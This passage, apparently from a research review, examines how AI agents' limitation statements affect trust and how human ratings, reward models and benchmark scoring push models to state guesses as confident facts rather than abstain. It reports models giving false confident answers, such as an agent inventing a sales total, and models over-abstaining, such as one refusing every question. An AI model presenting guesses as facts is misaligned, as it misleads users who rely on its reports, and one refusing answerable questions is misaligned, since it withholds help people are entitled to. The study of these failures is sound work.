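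Better evidence comes from a study of a human blogger. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers treated the blogger's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. If the same is true of AI, a disclaimer would be most likely to backfire among people who only glance at it, and asking users to consider what it means for their decision might help.

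This reaction is reasonable if the agent admits ignorance mainly when it would otherwise be wrong, like the selective agent in the earlier example. But a developer could train a model to produce modest phrases at random. A user who took one of these phrases as proof that the agent is selective would expect too much of its other answers.

First-person admissions might also produce unwarranted trust by making an agent seem more human. A person who says "I'm not sure" has usually noticed a gap in their knowledge, and users may assume that an agent has the same insight and would speak up whenever it was wrong. That assumption is risky, because Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' usual explanations did not convey the doubt present in their internal probabilities. The idea that human-seeming admissions produce unwarranted trust is plausible, but these experiments give it little support.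 A few participants in the medical experiment did suspect that the AI's hedges were there to make it seem human, but that suspicion is a reason to trust it less.

Impersonal wording would reduce the risk. "The west branch's file did not open" conveys the same fact as "I'm so sorry, I really struggled with the west branch's file", without suggesting that the agent has feelings or unusual self-knowledge. A record of how often the agent's unhedged answers are right would help more, because users could judge its accuracy directly.

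### Distrusted advice that people still follow

People can trust an adviser less after a disclosure and yet feel more obliged to follow the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) showed this in experiments with pairs of strangers. One person chose between two rolls of a die, each with its own list of small prizes, and the other recommended one. Almost everyone in a pilot test preferred the first roll's prizes, but in most conditions the adviser could win something only if the chooser took the second roll. Choosers could see both lists, so they did not need to rely on the adviser's knowledge.

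In the first experiment, some advisers had to write that they would get a roll themselves only if the chooser picked the inferior option. Among choosers whose adviser recommended that option, the disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale but raised the share who followed the bad advice from 53% to 81%. Choosers reported a stronger wish to help the adviser and more discomfort about rejecting the recommendation. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because disclosing the adviser's gain comes across as a plea to choose that option, like a beggar's request for money.

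Later experiments changed the prizes, the source of the disclosure, and how private the decision was. The table shows the share of choosers who followed a recommendation to take the inferior roll.

| Situation | No disclosure | Disclosure by a third party | Disclosure by the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 53% | not tested | 81% |
| Second, with larger prizes | 36% | not tested | 82% |
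| Third | not tested | 52% | 84% |
| Fourth, adviser unaware of the third party's disclosure | not tested | 47% | not tested |
| Fourth, adviser aware that the chooser knew | not tested | 72% | 92% |
| Fifth, decision in private | 15% | not tested | 59% |
| Fifth, decision in front of the adviser | 28% | not tested | 88% |
| Fifth, same choosers after reconsidering in private | 28% | not tested | 50% |

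Trust did not differ significantly between disclosure by the adviser and by a third party, but compliance did. This suggests that the information lowered trust, while the social situation created the pressure to comply. Choosers did not rate advisers who disclosed their interest as more honest, so they were probably not rewarding candour. When choosers could reconsider in private, 43% of those who had followed a disclosing adviser changed their minds.

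When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people can also worry that rejecting the advice would signal distrust. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports this effect in four experiments, three with medical scenarios and one with real money. For example, a patient might agree to a procedure to avoid implying that the doctor recommended it for the fee.

All of this evidence concerns human advisers with conflicts of interest, whereas a limitation statement concerns what an agent knows or can do. An agent that says it is missing a file has nothing to gain from the manager's decision, and the manager has no reason to worry about offending a program. Users also tend to decide without a human adviser present. The effect should therefore be much weaker for an ordinary admission of ignorance, although between people it persisted even when the decision was private.

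The effect might carry over better in two situations. In the first, an agent recommends a product and discloses that the agent's maker earns a commission, especially if a salesperson can see what the customer decides. In the second, a limitation statement doubles as a request, such as "I can't finish this unless you give me access to the whole server." A manager might agree to be helpful or to get the task moving, despite doubting that the agent needs that much access. Both are hypotheses, and a test would have to measure compliance as well as trust, because they moved in opposite directions in the experiments with people.

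The remedies that worked between people are easy to adapt to AI agents. The interface, rather than the agent, could disclose the commission, and customers could decide in private and have time to change their minds. When the agent requests access, it could offer a narrower option, such as sending one file, and make clear that the user can decline and still receive the partial total.

### Disclaimers that shift responsibility

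A notice that tells users to check important information makes them responsible for finding errors. This is fair if they have the time and knowledge to check, but many do not. The earlier research on standing disclaimers also gives little evidence that such notices make people more careful. A company could therefore cite the notice after a mistake even though it had not changed the user's behavior.

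Disclosure may also make the people who disclose less scrupulous, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found some evidence of this in their first experiment. Advisers who disclosed their interest thought they had given more honest advice than those who did not, although they recommended the inferior roll at least as often. When choosers took the inferior roll, the advisers could pick either roll for themselves. Of those who had disclosed, 62% took the better one, compared with 33% of those who had not. In the second experiment, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

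The closest parallel is with the people who develop and sell an AI model, since the model itself is not a person relieved of guilt. A team that has added "this assistant can make mistakes" might feel less urgency about fixing a known fault. These experiments do not show that companies behave this way, but the risk is a reason to judge a disclaimer by whether users act on it.

### Conditions that change the effect

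The same limitation statement can help one user and harm another, depending on the conditions below. The evidence comes from studies of AI systems unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Condition | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Giving a reason makes occasional abstentions more acceptable, but helps little when they are frequent. Repeated general warnings may lose their effect. | Moderate for abstentions, from one experiment with 599 people by Nahar and colleagues. Weak for habituation to warnings. |
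| Reason given | A reason or a useful alternative makes a refusal less frustrating. | Fairly strong for policy refusals, from Wester and colleagues and Zheng, Hu and colleagues. Thinner for technical limits. |
| Stakes | Unclear for limitation statements. Between people, larger prizes did not weaken the rise in compliance after a disclosure. | Weak. The evidence is from human advisers with conflicts of interest, and the top prize was a $50 voucher. |
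| Expectations | Users react better to limits they expect. Very low expectations can raise satisfaction but put people off trying the agent. | Moderate. The experiments used older or simulated assistants, and the link in the research on refusals is a correlation. |
| User's need for closure | People who prefer definite answers give lower overall ratings to systems that abstain. | Moderate to weak, from the same experiment by Nahar and colleagues. The trait did not change how much people disliked individual abstentions. |
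| Accuracy of the statement | Doubt helps when the answer is wrong and can harm when it is right. A false claim of inability should reduce trust once the user disproves it. | Moderate for hedged answers. For false claims of inability, an inference from research on human advisers, including that of Sah, Moore and MacCoun. |

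## How user ratings push agents towards confident answers

Developers use people's ratings of replies to train later models, so users' dislike of replies that admit limits can affect how those models answer. If raters tend to prefer definite answers, training can make a model give definite answers even when it lacks the information. The tests developers use to compare models can have the same effect.

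### From raters' choices to a model's style

The best-known way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Applied to the sales agent, it would work like this:

1. Raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. One reply is "Total sales last month were $412,000." The other gives the same figure but adds that the west branch's file would not open. A rater who cannot see the files doesn't know that the first reply is false, and may choose it because it looks complete.
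2. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores replies, so that its scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The agent writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the formula for the second step. For each pair of replies, training reduces the quantity

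−log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

where *R* is the reward model's score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If 60% of raters choose the confident total, the best fit is a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

The third step can turn this mild preference, shared by only three in five raters, into an almost constant habit. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and β sets its strength. With the standard form of the penalty, the best possible training result multiplies the odds of the confident reply by *e* to the power 0.41/β. An agent that starts by giving each reply half the time would end up giving the confident one 60% of the time if β is 1, 69% if β is 0.5, and 98% if β is 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum, and reward models also respond to much besides confidence.

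### Evidence from raters and reward models

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters give lower scores to replies that decline to answer, admit uncertainty or say little, and that reward models learn to do the same. The paper reports no new measurements, but experiments with users are consistent with its argument. Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with replies that declined to answer, and Do and Geyer's participants trusted biographies more when doubtful content was removed or blurred.

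An early study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 96% for "I am certain it's", 64% for "I believe it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". It seems unlikely that raters would often prefer an answer that people hardly ever rely on, though relying on an answer is not the same as preferring it.

Reward models show the bias more directly. Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to pairs of better and worse replies from a standard test. The reward models consistently scored a reply higher when it claimed a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 than when the same reply claimed 0 to 3, even if it was the worse reply in its pair. The researchers also asked models to state their confidence in answers to commonsense questions. The stated confidence varied widely before preference training but was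 mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a major ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. Ideally, a reward model would score plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong ones were plain, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

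Not every set of ratings penalises doubt. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined replies about images that were rated by an AI model, GPT-4V, rather than by people. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Those hedges included "suggests" and "likely", which describe uncertain evidence rather than an unsure speaker. People made a similar distinction when judging human advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

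Developers can reduce the bias without discarding the ratings. In one of the remedies that Leng and colleagues tested, they retrained the reward model to favour high stated confidence on better replies and low stated confidence on worse ones. For one model, this cut the calibration error on maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. Their other remedy adjusts the reward during training:

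adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − average)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reply's score without its statement of confidence, the average is taken over recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a reply that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores a point below. This works only if wrong answers get low scores. It would do nothing about the false sales total if the reward model already scored that reply highly.

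Fein and colleagues instead found the pattern in each reward model's internal activity that corresponds to hedging, and removed it. Average accuracy on a broad test stayed at 70.1%. The corrected reward models favoured plain answers on questions they had got right and hedged answers on those they had got wrong. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these models, so the effect on the answers users would see is unknown.

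### Tests that reward guessing

A model can learn to state guesses as facts even if no rater dislikes answers that express doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text from patterns, but isolated facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

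Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points and a reply with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

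*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with two OpenAI models that answered 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions if it lost one point, or three, for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
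|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty of at least one point reverses the order.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. Right answers still earn one point and abstentions nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

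*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the 80% answer would lose 1 point on average.

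They also tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

| Model | Right answers, without safeguard | Right answers, with safeguard | Score if an error costs 1, without safeguard | Score if an error costs 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
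| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

For all four models, a developer who counted only right answers would reject the safeguard, but one who also deducted a point for each error would adopt it.

Changing the tests may not be enough. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a new scoring rule changes training directly only when the test's questions are also used for training. Kalai and colleagues expect a wider effect, because developers also use test scores to choose their data, their methods and which models to release.

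### Training with a price on errors

Developers can also reward agents during training for abstaining, with a larger reward when an error is more likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a way to do this for agents that search for information. Ordinary rewards for right and wrong answers give such an agent no reason to abstain when a search fails. The method estimates *p*, the agent's chance of answering a question correctly, and sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*. If a right answer earns one point and *p* is accurate, answering earns more on average than abstaining when *p* is above 50%. A further adjustment discourages the agent from abstaining too much.

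That adjustment addresses a real risk. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with different rewards for "I don't know". When abstaining lost half a point, Granite never abstained and got 50.8% of the questions wrong. When abstaining earned 0.3 points, it abstained on every question. Qwen handled that same reward better, abstaining on 41% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also gave fewer right ones. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely said "I don't know" to begin with, so there were almost no abstentions to reward during training.

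*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a related problem with another small model, which was trained to solve school maths problems. When the penalty for errors was low, the model kept answering most of the problems on which abstaining would have earned more. When the penalty was high, it abstained even on problems it had solved every time before this training. At an intermediate penalty, whether it abstained depended partly on how hard it found the problem. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight earlier attempts and on 1% of the rest. Larger models may have more information about their own chances of being right.

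### How well abstentions and hedges match accuracy

The scores of the four larger models show how often they abstained when nobody told them how their answers would be scored. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of questions right and scored 43 with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so it must have got about 28% wrong and abstained on about 1%. By the same calculation, Grok 4 abstained on about 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained most often, but when it did answer, it was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini 3 Pro. Kalai and colleagues used the models' default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison.

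The models abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold, but still far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had found even less adjustment when it tested 11 leading models on maths, medicine and science. It stated the penalty for an error, but the models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, since a model might detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning.

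Hedges are also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people how much confidence various hedged sentences conveyed, and used the ratings to convert models' wording into percentages. On short factual questions, the confidence conveyed by GPT-5-mini's wording differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34 points, and the same instruction reduced a large Qwen model's gap from 30 points to 19.

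A model may use "probably" differently from people but consistently, in which case users could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a statement, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many answers contradicted the statement. They then averaged the confidence behind each hedging phrase in one set of questions and used that average to predict the model's confidence when the phrase appeared again.

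For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set, but by 26 on questions from other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 8 and 12 points. For all 13 models, the predictions were less accurate on the unfamiliar sets. A manager who has learned what "probably" means in an agent's sales reports therefore can't assume it means the same in its summary of a contract. This study measured whether hedges match a model's internal confidence. That confidence can be wrong, because a model may repeat the same false answer every time.

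None of these measurements covers models released in the second half of 2026.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much better each is.

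The ranking doesn't determine how often a model should guess. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and no answer *u*, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds *u*. Any *u* between 0 and 1 fits the ranking. If *u* is 0.1, the model should guess whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right, but if *u* is 0.9, it should guess only when it has more than a 90% chance. It is also unclear where the ranking would place a partial total with a note about a missing file.

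Anthropic has used a broader principle, truthfulness. It is one of the written principles behind Constitutional AI, the company's 2022 training method, as *The Polite Liar* notes. Truthfulness rules out the false sales total, which OpenAI's ranking only places last. But it doesn't determine whether the agent should give a partial total, hedge or abstain, since all three can be truthful. *The Polite Liar* also argues that human preference data still put helpfulness and harmlessness first. If so, a written principle has to compete with the ratings.

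### When users are right to mark abstentions down

Low ratings for abstentions are sometimes justified, because a user who gets "I don't know" from a model that could have answered has missed out on an answer. In one test, a Llama model wrongly declined more than half of the answerable questions, and poor ratings for those refusals would be justified.

In the experiment with the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro gave ten fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions when the safeguard was on. The safeguard was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right one did good. GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones, so its threshold was about a quarter. Someone checking the dose of a medicine should want the safeguard, but someone looking for quiz ideas could reasonably prefer either model without it, because a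 wrong suggestion does little harm.

Developers who ignored these complaints could end up with a model like Granite, which avoided all errors by never answering. But a rater who doesn't know the answer usually can't tell a needless abstention from a justified one, and may mark both down equally. The reward model then learns to penalize abstaining in general.

One remedy would be to give raters the information they lack. Raters who could see that the west branch's file was locked would probably mark down the $412,000 total and favour the reply that mentioned the file. If they could see that the file had opened normally, they would have good reason to penalise an agent that claimed it hadn't. For questions of fact, developers could show raters the correct answer, or collect ratings again once users have found out whether the reply was right. Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that timing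 would matter a great deal, since people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally until they learned which were right.
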